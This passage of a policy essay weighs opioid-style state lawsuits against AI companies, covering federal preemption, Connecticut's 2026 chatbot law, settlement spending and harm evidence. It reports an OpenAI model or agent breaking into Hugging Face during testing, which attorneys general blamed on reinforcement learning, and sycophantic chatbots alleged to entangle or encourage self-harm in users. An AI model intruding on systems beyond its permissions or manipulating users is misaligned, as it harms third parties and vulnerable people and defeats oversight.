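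The comparison is weakest on dependence. Opioids cause physical dependence and withdrawal, which doctors can observe. A chatbot would have to create dependence through conversation, and there is much less evidence that this happens. Supporters of the lawsuits also disagree about whether companies intended it. Bergman said in a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which he founded, that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users" and gain market share. The attorneys general wrote in December that training could make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend. Both may be partly right, since a company could produce the behaviour by accident and keep it because users come back. Only the companies' internal records are likely to show what they intended.

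The complaint about federal inaction does not match the opioid cases well. Opioids were tightly regulated, and the states complained that the companies had evaded the controls. Tong complains that AI has too few controls. He spoke of an "inexcusable federal vacuum" in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In the February interview, Bonta warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI because of its record of gridlock on the subject.

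For supporters, this difference strengthens the case, because an injured user has fewer other places to turn. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to evaluate state AI laws and eliminate the "most onerous" ones, with an exception for child safety. A suit under an old consumer protection statute does not depend on any new AI law, so the federal government may find it harder to stop.

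The two fights are most alike in their legal basis. Connecticut used its Unfair Trade Practices Act against Purdue and could use it against an AI company. In the December letter, the attorneys general listed four duties that their states' laws already impose: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. The law firm Buchalter reached a similar conclusion about Tong's memorandum in *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026).

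The attorneys general also raised criminal law. In many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and it is illegal to give mental health advice without a licence. This part of the letter is less convincing because lawmakers wrote these offences with human offenders in mind, and it is unclear how a prosecutor would prove that a company intended what its chatbot wrote.

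### Suing before the harm is fully known

West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001, but the largest opioid settlement came 20 years later. By then, opioid overdoses had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. If the states had won strong limits on the companies earlier, they might have prevented some of those deaths. The Sackler family also took billions out of Purdue in the meantime.

The attorneys general do not want to wait for similar evidence about AI. They wrote in December that their support for innovation does not extend to "using our residents, especially children, as guinea pigs." Tong said the companies were in "an arms race to deploy ever more powerful, profitable and capable technology." If he is right, each year of delay exposes more people to products that regulators understand less well.

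A company may also fail before it pays. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, ten months after receiving the letter. More than 40 attorneys general, including Tong, are now trying to protect its users' private conversations, which the company wants to sell, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

The states acted against Purdue fairly early, but the first settlements were small and, by Connecticut's account, did not end the deception. An early lawsuit against an AI company could fail in the same way if it produced only a modest payment and a few new warnings.

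The states have already tried to act on risk in one case. During testing in July 2026, an OpenAI model or agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's products "may pose an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm." They demanded that the company stop the tests until it showed it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama is investigating under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California Attorney General Bonta's November suit alleges that the attack was foreseeable, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

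The approach used in the opioid lawsuits may not work this early, because it relied heavily on harm that had already happened. Counties could point to overdoses and to what they had spent on them. A state that sues over a risk has no comparable record and will find it hard to put a dollar value on the harm.

Supporters can reply that a deception case does not need that kind of proof. A company can break the law by making a misleading statement that matters to consumers, whether or not its product injures anyone. Civil penalties do not require proof of a loss either. Unfairness is usually harder to show, because it concerns the injury a practice causes. But under the federal standard, which many states follow, the practice need only be likely to cause substantial injury.

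The 2007 cases against Purdue depended on what the company knew and what its staff told doctors, and did not require a count of overdoses. A state suing an AI company would still need evidence that the company's safety claims were misleading, such as test results, complaints or warnings from staff. It could subpoena this evidence long before anyone had measured the harm across the population.

The states would probably lose leverage by suing early. They obtained far more from the opioid industry once it faced thousands of lawsuits over the epidemic than they had in 2007. California Attorney General Bonta might accept less money in exchange for a safer product. Discussing the state's case against Meta in KCLU's *California attorney general discusses lawsuit against Meta* (2026), he called financial recovery "secondary to the business-practice changes we're seeking." But companies tend to accept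 expensive changes when the alternative is worse. Without large damages claims, the states would have to rely on the threat of civil penalties, whose size would depend on how a court counts violations.

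## The case that AI is unlike opioids and that state courts should not set its rules

Opponents of opioid-style lawsuits against AI companies have different reasons, and some disagree with one another. The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard so that American companies can stay ahead of foreign rivals. Free-market lawyers mostly object to making rules in court, whatever the product. Civil libertarians worry that a company facing lawsuits over what its chatbot writes may stop the chatbot from discussing lawful but sensitive subjects.

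AI companies have a financial interest in all of these arguments. xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on tools that generate fake nude images of real people, arguing that the ban restricts too much speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

A person can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

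### How chatbots differ from opioids

Opioids act mainly by binding to receptors in the nervous system, which relieves pain but also slows breathing and, with repeated use, causes physical dependence. Researchers can measure how these effects change with the dose, but a chatbot has no equivalent of a dose. The same model might write computer code for one person and talk to another about suicide, so researchers can learn little about its other uses from evidence about one.

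This matters most for the remedy. When Johnson & Johnson stopped selling opioids, patients could still get painkillers from other companies. An AI company that recalled its main model would take away thousands of uses, nearly all of them harmless. Tong and 35 other attorneys general acknowledged that AI would help people in health care and public safety when they wrote to Congress in November 2025, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025). But opioids also have important benefits, for example after surgery, and this did not protect the companies. The states objected mainly to how the companies marketed and supplied the drugs.

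A chatbot also does its harm mostly through words, which gives the companies possible defences under the First Amendment and Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Civil libertarians also worry about how companies' efforts to avoid liability would affect users. A company can reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, which would shut out an adult grieving a brother's suicide. It can also monitor its users more closely. In December 2025, the attorneys general asked companies to notify people exposed to harmful outputs, which a company can do only if it keeps and examines private conversations.

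What a chatbot writes depends heavily on what the user tells it. Most ChatGPT users never express beliefs like Stein-Erik Soelberg's, so a company can argue that the danger came from the user's illness. This difference from opioids is smaller than it looks, because most patients who took prescription opioids did not become addicted, and Purdue was still responsible for misleading doctors about the risk to those who did. The complaint about sycophancy is also that the product worsens problems the user already has.

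A clearer difference is that heavy chatbot use has no known equivalent of physical withdrawal from opioids, so a state would have to prove dependence from users' behaviour.

AI companies also update or replace their models every few months. The active ingredient in OxyContin stayed the same throughout the litigation, so evidence about patients in 2001 was still relevant in 2019. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so a court that found a flaw in GPT-4o might order OpenAI to fix something that few people still use. A company's testing practices probably last longer than any one model, so an order about testing would be more useful.

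Nearly all of these differences concern the harm that a product does, so they matter much less if a state sues over deception.

### The objection to making policy by lawsuit

Even if chatbots were as harmful as opioids, someone would have to decide which safeguards do enough good to justify their drawbacks. Critics of regulation by lawsuit think legislators should decide. They worry about outcomes like the opioid settlements, which set up a clearinghouse for drug distributors' data. The clearinghouse may well be a good system, but no legislature designed it, and patients who might find their prescriptions harder to fill took no part in the talks.

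The 16 changes that attorneys general asked AI companies to make could become rules through settlements. A legislature considering model recalls would normally hold hearings, and it could amend the law if recalls worked badly. In a settlement, a few large companies and the attorneys general would negotiate the terms in private. If those terms became the accepted standard, smaller developers would have to meet them without having taken part in the negotiations.

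The people who sue also have their own incentives. A large settlement is good publicity for an elected attorney general, and Tong lists the opioid recoveries on his campaign website. Private lawyers who work for a share of the money have a reason to prefer cash to a safer product. In West Virginia's first case against Purdue, private lawyers received about a third of the settlement.

States could also impose conflicting rules. One state's settlement might require a company to alert the police when a user threatens suicide, while another state treats that alert as a breach of privacy. The company would then have to run its product differently in each state. If one state's terms were merely stricter, the company might follow them everywhere, and people in other states would live under rules their own officials had never approved.

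Differences between states have so far been more of a problem with statutes than with lawsuits. States tend to negotiate large settlements together, and the opioid companies accepted much the same terms across the country. State bans on unfair and deceptive practices are also similar. But Florida and California have each sued OpenAI on their own, and separate cases can end in different court orders.

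Supporters of the lawsuits reply that states go to court when legislators have failed. This describes the tobacco litigation fairly well. In 1997 the states and the cigarette companies agreed on a national settlement that needed an act of Congress. The Senate's bill failed in June 1998, and 46 states settled without Congress that November. The argument fits opioids less well because the failure there was mostly in enforcement, although Congress made things worse in 2016 by making it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration to halt suspicious shipments.

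Some judges expect AI to follow the same course. At a bar association discussion in the fall of 2026, the chief judge of the federal court in Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this," according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

An opponent can answer that legislators sometimes choose to do nothing. Members of Congress may think it is too early for detailed rules, or that existing law is good enough. State legislatures have also been active. Connecticut's passed a bill on AI harms in 2026, which weakens the claim that its attorney general has to make rules through the courts.

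Only people who object specifically to courts setting the rules can give that answer. Anyone who wants legislatures to write the rules should be fairly content when Connecticut's legislature writes some. The White House is not content, because it objects to state rules whether courts or legislatures make them.

### The attempt to replace state rules with a federal one

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, a power called federal preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, but Congress dropped the ban in July. In November lawmakers considered adding a ban to a military funding bill. Tong called this "a handout to Big Tech." *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports at least two failed attempts at preemption before President Trump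 acted on his own.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He argued that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models. He also argued that some state laws unlawfully regulate business beyond the state's borders. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump gave federal officials several instructions:

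- The Justice Department was to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), were to look for ways in which federal rules might override state ones.
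- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

The order's child safety exception applies only to the draft law, so the task force can challenge state laws that protect children.

#### What the order can and cannot do

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. The Justice Department can sue a state, but a judge decides whether the law stands. The order also creates no legal rights, so an AI company that Connecticut sued could not use it as a defence. The grant conditions may be more effective, since a state that needs the money might agree not to enforce its own law.

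The court challenges have had mixed results. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although the timing alone does not prove it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the department as well. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling did not settle whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI has appealed.

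In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general told the FCC that it has no authority over information services such as AI and therefore cannot preempt state laws on them, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline. Federal law already bans deceptive business practices. The FTC argued that this ban overrides a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers, because the company would have to deceive its users to comply. It applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. An agency's policy statement also does not normally bind a court.

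#### The bills in Congress

Democrats began to take part in the preemption bills in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft paired preemption with federal duties, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state laws would take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

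In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of those risks, or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action.

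On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. A federal floor would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place, so it would do little to help companies that want one national rule. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September.

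In September 2026, 26 attorneys general sent Congress a letter asking for immediate federal regulation of AI that "maintains states' ability to oversee the industry," in the words of the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Connecticut joined the letter, according to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

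Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats are then set to control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. Trump could still veto a bill that he thought left the states too much power.

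### Whether any of this would stop consumer protection suits

No federal action so far stops a state from suing an AI company under a general consumer protection law such as Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act. Most federal proposals would also leave that power in place.

| Measure | State rules it targets | Effect on general consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025, failed) | State AI laws | None, according to Obernolte |
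| Executive order (December 2025) | "Onerous" AI laws | None directly |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Rules on AI development; penalties for what third parties do with a model | States could still enforce it, with some doubt about third parties |
| FTC statement (proposed July 2026) | Laws that make models alter truthful answers | Probably none on a suit over false safety claims |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers about catastrophic risk | States could still enforce it, with some doubt about remedies |
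| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws | Unknown without a text |

Supporters of the 2025 ban said that even it would have allowed such suits. Obernolte said in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) that it did not block traditional consumer protection enforcement, though a judge could have disagreed. In *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), the law firm Kelley Drye expected attorneys general to use their general powers whatever Congress did.

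The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says states should keep enforcing "laws of general applicability," including consumer protection laws, but should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving a model. These principles could conflict in the Soelberg case. OpenAI could argue that Connecticut may not penalise it for the death of Soelberg's mother, because killing her was a crime, but that argument would not cover his suicide, which was not. The framework does not explain which principle should prevail when a state uses a general law in such a case.

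Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a state could probably sue but might have trouble getting some of the remedies it wanted. The bill protects laws that protect minors and generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. But its ban on new duties also covers any "order, or other requirement," and a company could argue that this includes a court order to hire outside auditors. The ban applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face is closer to that definition than a suit over a teenager's suicide, which is far outside it.

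The same bill would give attorneys general who opted in a new power to sue developers that broke the federal reporting rules. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, compared with a $5,000 maximum in Connecticut's own consumer protection law. The federal government could put a state's case on hold by bringing its own.

Congress could go much further. In 2005, after many cities had sued gun makers, it barred most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their guns. The FRONTIER Act contains a comparable shield for the outside auditors it would license, but none for AI developers.

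## The case that such lawsuits come too late and change too little

Some people agree with the attorneys general that AI is dangerous but, like the attorneys general's critics, think lawsuits are a poor way to deal with it. They accept the comparison with opioids but see it as a reason to pass laws now. The states obtained most of their opioid money after the drugs had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and they could be late again if they rely on lawsuits against AI companies.

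Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, wants to regulate AI companions much as the United States regulates drugs. A drug company has to show that a product is safe before selling it, while software companies have mostly faced no such requirement. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes that companies get approval before launching new companions and that regulators be able to recall those already in use. A company could bring back a recalled product after showing that it was safe.

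Bernstein doubts that companies will fix the problem themselves, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging will lose users to rivals. A recall power would apply to every company. Most recalls of drugs and cars are voluntary, so she expects the power to work mainly by making companies test more carefully.

In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who has argued for a right to "freedom from addiction," criticised the states' agreement with Meta because it contains no duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. Without that duty, a company can complete every step on a fixed list and still run a harmful product. Lawrence also worried that industries tend to capture the bodies that oversee their self-regulation. He was speaking about social media, but both concerns would apply to a settlement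 with an AI company.

### How late the opioid settlements were

Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996. The largest opioid settlement came 25 years later, and the final Purdue settlement took effect 30 years after the launch. Federal health statistics show how many more people were dying by each stage of the litigation.

| Year | Stage of the litigation | Opioid overdose deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
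| 2001 | West Virginia sues Purdue | About 9,500 |
| 2007 | 26 states settle with Purdue for $19.5 million | About 18,500 |
| 2014 | Chicago and two California counties sue | About 28,600 |
| 2017 | Federal judges combine the local governments' suits | About 47,600 |
| 2021 | Distributors and Johnson & Johnson agree to settle | About 80,400 |

Earlier settlements might not have prevented all these deaths, because the drugs causing them changed. Prescription opioids drove the early increase. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin. From about 2013, dealers increasingly sold illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. By 2021 almost nine in ten opioid deaths involved synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl.

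Doctors had also been prescribing fewer opioids since about 2012, so the limits on marketing and the tracking of pharmacies' orders applied to a supply of pills that had already shrunk and was no longer the main cause of death. This supports the argument that such lawsuits come too late better than the death toll alone does. A settlement that takes 20 years can address the previous decade's problem, and with AI that could happen much sooner because companies replace their models so often. The settlement money remained more useful than the limits and tracking, since a county can use it to treat people addicted to fentanyl.

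Suing early is not enough by itself. West Virginia sued early over opioids, and its first settlement was small. Eight states sued OpenAI less than four years after it released ChatGPT, but they could still wait a long time for a result.

The opioid record also weakens the case for requiring approval in advance, because OxyContin had it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1995 with a label stating that its slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. In 2001 the agency removed that statement and strengthened the warnings, but left the drug on the market. Bernstein is probably right that regulators rarely need to force a recall, but they can be very slow to ask for one. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER, another opioid, which people were injecting and which the agency had approved 11 years earlier. Endo complied.

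### How governments spent the money

The 1998 tobacco settlement is the usual warning about how states spend money from such lawsuits. The cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states could spend it on anything. From 2000 to 2005, they spent less than 4% of the money on tobacco control and used more than a fifth to fill budget gaps. Lawrence recalled that some had gone to police gymnasiums.

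The settlement probably still reduced smoking. The largest companies immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, which discouraged some people, especially teenagers, from buying cigarettes. A settlement with an AI company is unlikely to have this effect, since many people use chatbots for free.

Officials who negotiated the opioid settlements tried to avoid a repeat of the tobacco spending, according to KFF Health News' *Sock Hops and Concerts*. The largest settlements require governments to spend at least 85% of the money on opioid remediation, which includes treatment, prevention and other ways of reducing the harm from addiction, and they suggest many uses. But governments have a lot of freedom to decide what counts, and it is often unclear who should stop improper spending. Pattani (2026), in *Leadership Vacuum*, describes New York's difficulty finding a watchdog agency. Attorneys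 general won the settlements but may have little control over the spending, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid settlement funds misused nationwide*.

The best national figures come from a yearly search of government records by KFF Health News, working with public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Shatterproof, an addiction nonprofit. They found that governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion in opioid settlement money in 2025. Pattani (2026), in *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*, reports that about 9% of this went to housing. Of the nearly $2.7 billion spent or committed in 2024, about $615 million went to treatment, $279 million to overdose reversal medicines and related training, and $237 million to prevention. The researchers could not trace about 20% of the 2024 money through public records.

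Spending has also been slow. Governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023 but spent or committed only about a third of it in those years, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*. They set aside another third for later, which may be sensible because the money has to last nearly two decades.

Connecticut put $58.6 million, about a tenth of the total it expects to receive, into a program that gives people with substance use disorders a rental voucher and a case manager. The program is clearly connected to addiction because participants must have a verified disorder.

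Some opioid settlement money has gone to purchases with little connection to the opioid crisis. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in West Virginia. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) reports that Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20% of its settlement money and that millions of dollars went to police equipment and technology. Irvington, New Jersey, spent more than $600,000 on concerts. The state's acting comptroller called this a misuse of the money and wanted the township to repay it, while Irvington said the concerts had reduced stigma and led at least four people to seek treatment on the spot.

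These examples account for a small share of the spending. KFF Health News found that law enforcement projects received more than $61 million nationwide in 2024, about 2% of the spending that the researchers could trace. A bigger problem may be that governments use settlement money for things they were already funding. New Brunswick, New Jersey, spent $520,000 on homeless services and described the money in its report to the state as "budgetary offsets and allocations." *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a similar dispute over Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget. If a city pays for an existing clinic with opioid money and spends the savings elsewhere, the money appears well spent in the records, but nobody gets extra treatment.

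The opioid money has still been better spent than the tobacco money. Treatment alone received about 23% of the traceable opioid spending in 2024, many times the share of tobacco money that went to tobacco control. The two programs differ, but the written limits on how opioid money could be used probably helped. Lawrence was disappointed that the Meta settlement only recommends good uses for the money, as this is closer to the tobacco approach.

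It is harder to tell whether the spending has saved lives. Opioid deaths fell to about 55,000 nationally in 2024. In Michigan, deaths from all drugs fell from 3,096 in 2021 to about 1,700 in 2025, and CBS News reported that experts partly credited naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Settlement money has paid for a lot of naloxone. But two Michigan cities with millions in settlement money had not spent any of it by December, so other causes must have contributed to the decline.

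### Connecticut's 2026 law

Connecticut offers an example of making rules in advance. A broader AI bill failed in 2025 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it, fearing it would hamper innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. In 2026 the Senate passed a new bill by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont signed it on 27 May. He and Attorney General Tong had proposed the bill's social media provisions, and Tong's office had supported the chatbot rules, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Final Passage of Legislation* (2026).

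The table sets out the parts that matter most here, from the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| Subject | Takes effect | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at developers of the most advanced AI | October 2026 | No punishment for reporting catastrophic risks; anonymous reporting systems at the largest developers by January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1,000 per violation |
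| AI companions | January 2027 | Detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help; disclose that the companion is AI; extra protections for minors | Attorney general only, as an unfair trade practice |
| Minors on social media | January 2028 | Parental consent for personalised feeds; a default limit of one hour a day on those feeds; no overnight notifications about them by default; health warnings | As an unfair trade practice |

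The definition of an AI companion is broad enough that it probably covers ChatGPT. It includes any AI that gives human-like answers in conversation and can sustain a relationship over several sessions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. If a reasonable person might mistake the companion for a human, the company has to tell users that it isn't one, either with a permanent notice or with reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

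A company that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 must also take measures to stop the companion from encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic or sexual conversations, or manipulating the user into staying longer. The law's examples of manipulation include excessive praise and pretending to be hurt when a user wants to leave. The ban on excessive praise is unusually direct because it makes one form of sycophancy unlawful without requiring the state to prove that it injured anyone.

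This is much less than Bernstein wants. The law does not require companions to be approved before release or create a general duty of care. The protections for minors have to "meet or exceed industry standards," so if those standards are low, a company might comply without doing much. The closest thing to an outside check is a pilot program, described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), that lets the state approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with AI and privacy laws.

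The social media rules also have a gap, because a platform that makes a reasonable attempt to determine a user's age and fails can treat the user as an adult unless it learns that the user is a minor.

The law still relies on the attorney general to find violations and sue, but it makes some of those lawsuits easier to win. Under the old statute, Tong would have to persuade a judge that failing to remind a teenager that a companion is a machine was unfair or deceptive. From January, he will only have to show that the company did not give a required reminder. Families gain less, because they cannot sue under the companion rules themselves.

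Six other states had already passed laws on harmful conversations with chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2026). That was faster than the response to opioids, although all these laws came after the first reported deaths.

### The September letter to Congress

The letter that 26 attorneys general sent to Congress on 23 September 2026 asked for much broader rules. New York's Letitia James led the group, which included Tong and Bonta. They wrote mainly about the most advanced AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They blamed reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for achieving a goal, because it can teach the model to act recklessly.

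Their demands, listed in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), included expert federal oversight of safety testing and government investigations of AI incidents with public findings. They also wanted safety decisions free from pressure to maximise profit, and international cooperation on the pace of development. They wanted Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules.

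Like Bernstein, the attorneys general thought competition would prevent companies from solving the problem alone. They wrote that the companies' incentives "make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness," Connecticut Daily Intel reported. Tong said that Connecticut was doing what it could "through legislation and litigation" but needed leadership from Washington.

Attorneys general who sue AI companies evidently do not think lawsuits are enough. The case for acting before harm occurs is stronger for the dangers in this letter than for most harm from chatbots. A court can order a company to pay for an attack on critical infrastructure, but the money might not repair the damage, and no state court can arrange international cooperation.

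### Whether such laws would pass without lawsuits

People who defend the lawsuits reply that legislators rarely act until someone has sued. Bernstein's own account gives them some support. She traces public awareness of AI companions to a lawsuit in late 2024 by the parents of a teenager who had killed himself. Connecticut passed its law about 18 months later. Other things changed in that time, so the lawsuit may have been only one reason.

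Lawsuits also produce evidence that legislators have trouble getting. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, told Hendrix that disclosures in social media cases showed that very few users change their default settings. A protection that users have to turn on will therefore reach few people, but Connecticut's limits on social media apply by default.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing AI companies, thought the states had obtained more from Meta than a legislature could have. Companies regularly challenge online safety laws under the First Amendment, arguing that the laws restrict speech or force them to speak. A company is much less likely to challenge terms it agreed to in a settlement. Jain also pointed out that some courts now accept that rules about a product's design do not restrict speech, which would make laws passed before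 harm occurs easier to defend.

The history of tobacco supports both sides. Lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of the companies' documents public, and those documents helped the case for regulation. But Congress did not give the FDA power over cigarettes until 2009, 11 years after the states had settled.

A settlement might delay a law. Lawrence thought that Meta could later cite its compliance as proof that it had done enough, so that the settlement's minimum requirements became the most anyone could expect. But he also thought the settlement would help other people who sue, because a company that has already made a change cannot easily tell a judge that the change is impossible. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who helped negotiate the settlement, welcomed it as a great step, according to Cooper, but said it also showed why Congress should pass the Kids Online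 Safety Act, a bill whose supporters want a federal duty of care.

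## How much harm there is, and whether it can be traced to the companies

Anyone who wants to sue or regulate AI companies needs some idea of how much harm their chatbots do. Researchers know a fair amount about how many people use chatbots and how many of those people are in distress, but very little about how many the products have harmed. They know much more about the harm from opioids, because they could count the deaths, and they eventually showed that one company's marketing probably explained a large share of them.

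### What researchers know about opioids

About 806,000 people in the United States died from opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, according to the CDC. Many of them had taken illegal drugs. From 1999 to 2020, overdoses involving any opioid killed more than 564,000 people, according to the CDC's *Understanding the Opioid Overdose Epidemic*. Prescription opioids accounted for more than 263,000 of those deaths, just under half, according to *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*. Some of those people had probably also taken heroin or fentanyl.

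Prescription drugs now cause a much smaller share of the deaths. The table gives age-adjusted rates from CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026). If a death involved two types of opioid, it counts in both rows.

| Type of opioid | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2023 | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl | 22.2 | 14.3 |
| Natural and semisynthetic opioids such as morphine and oxycodone | 2.9 | 2.3 |
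| Methadone | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Heroin | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Total opioid deaths fell again in 2025, to an estimated 44,564, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). These figures are fairly reliable because officials investigate overdoses and usually record the drugs involved. The records listed specific drugs for 96% of overdose deaths in 2024, but nobody keeps a comparable record of chatbot use.

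Death counts do not show who was responsible. A lawyer for Purdue blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied opioids or street drugs to those without a valid prescription, and said the company controlled neither. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate how much OxyContin and its marketing had contributed.

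When Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) made doctors prescribe the most tightly controlled painkillers on triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue learned this from focus groups before the launch, and the firm that ran them recommended promoting the drug only in states without the forms. The old paperwork rules kept much of the drug and its marketing out of those five states, which created something close to an experiment.

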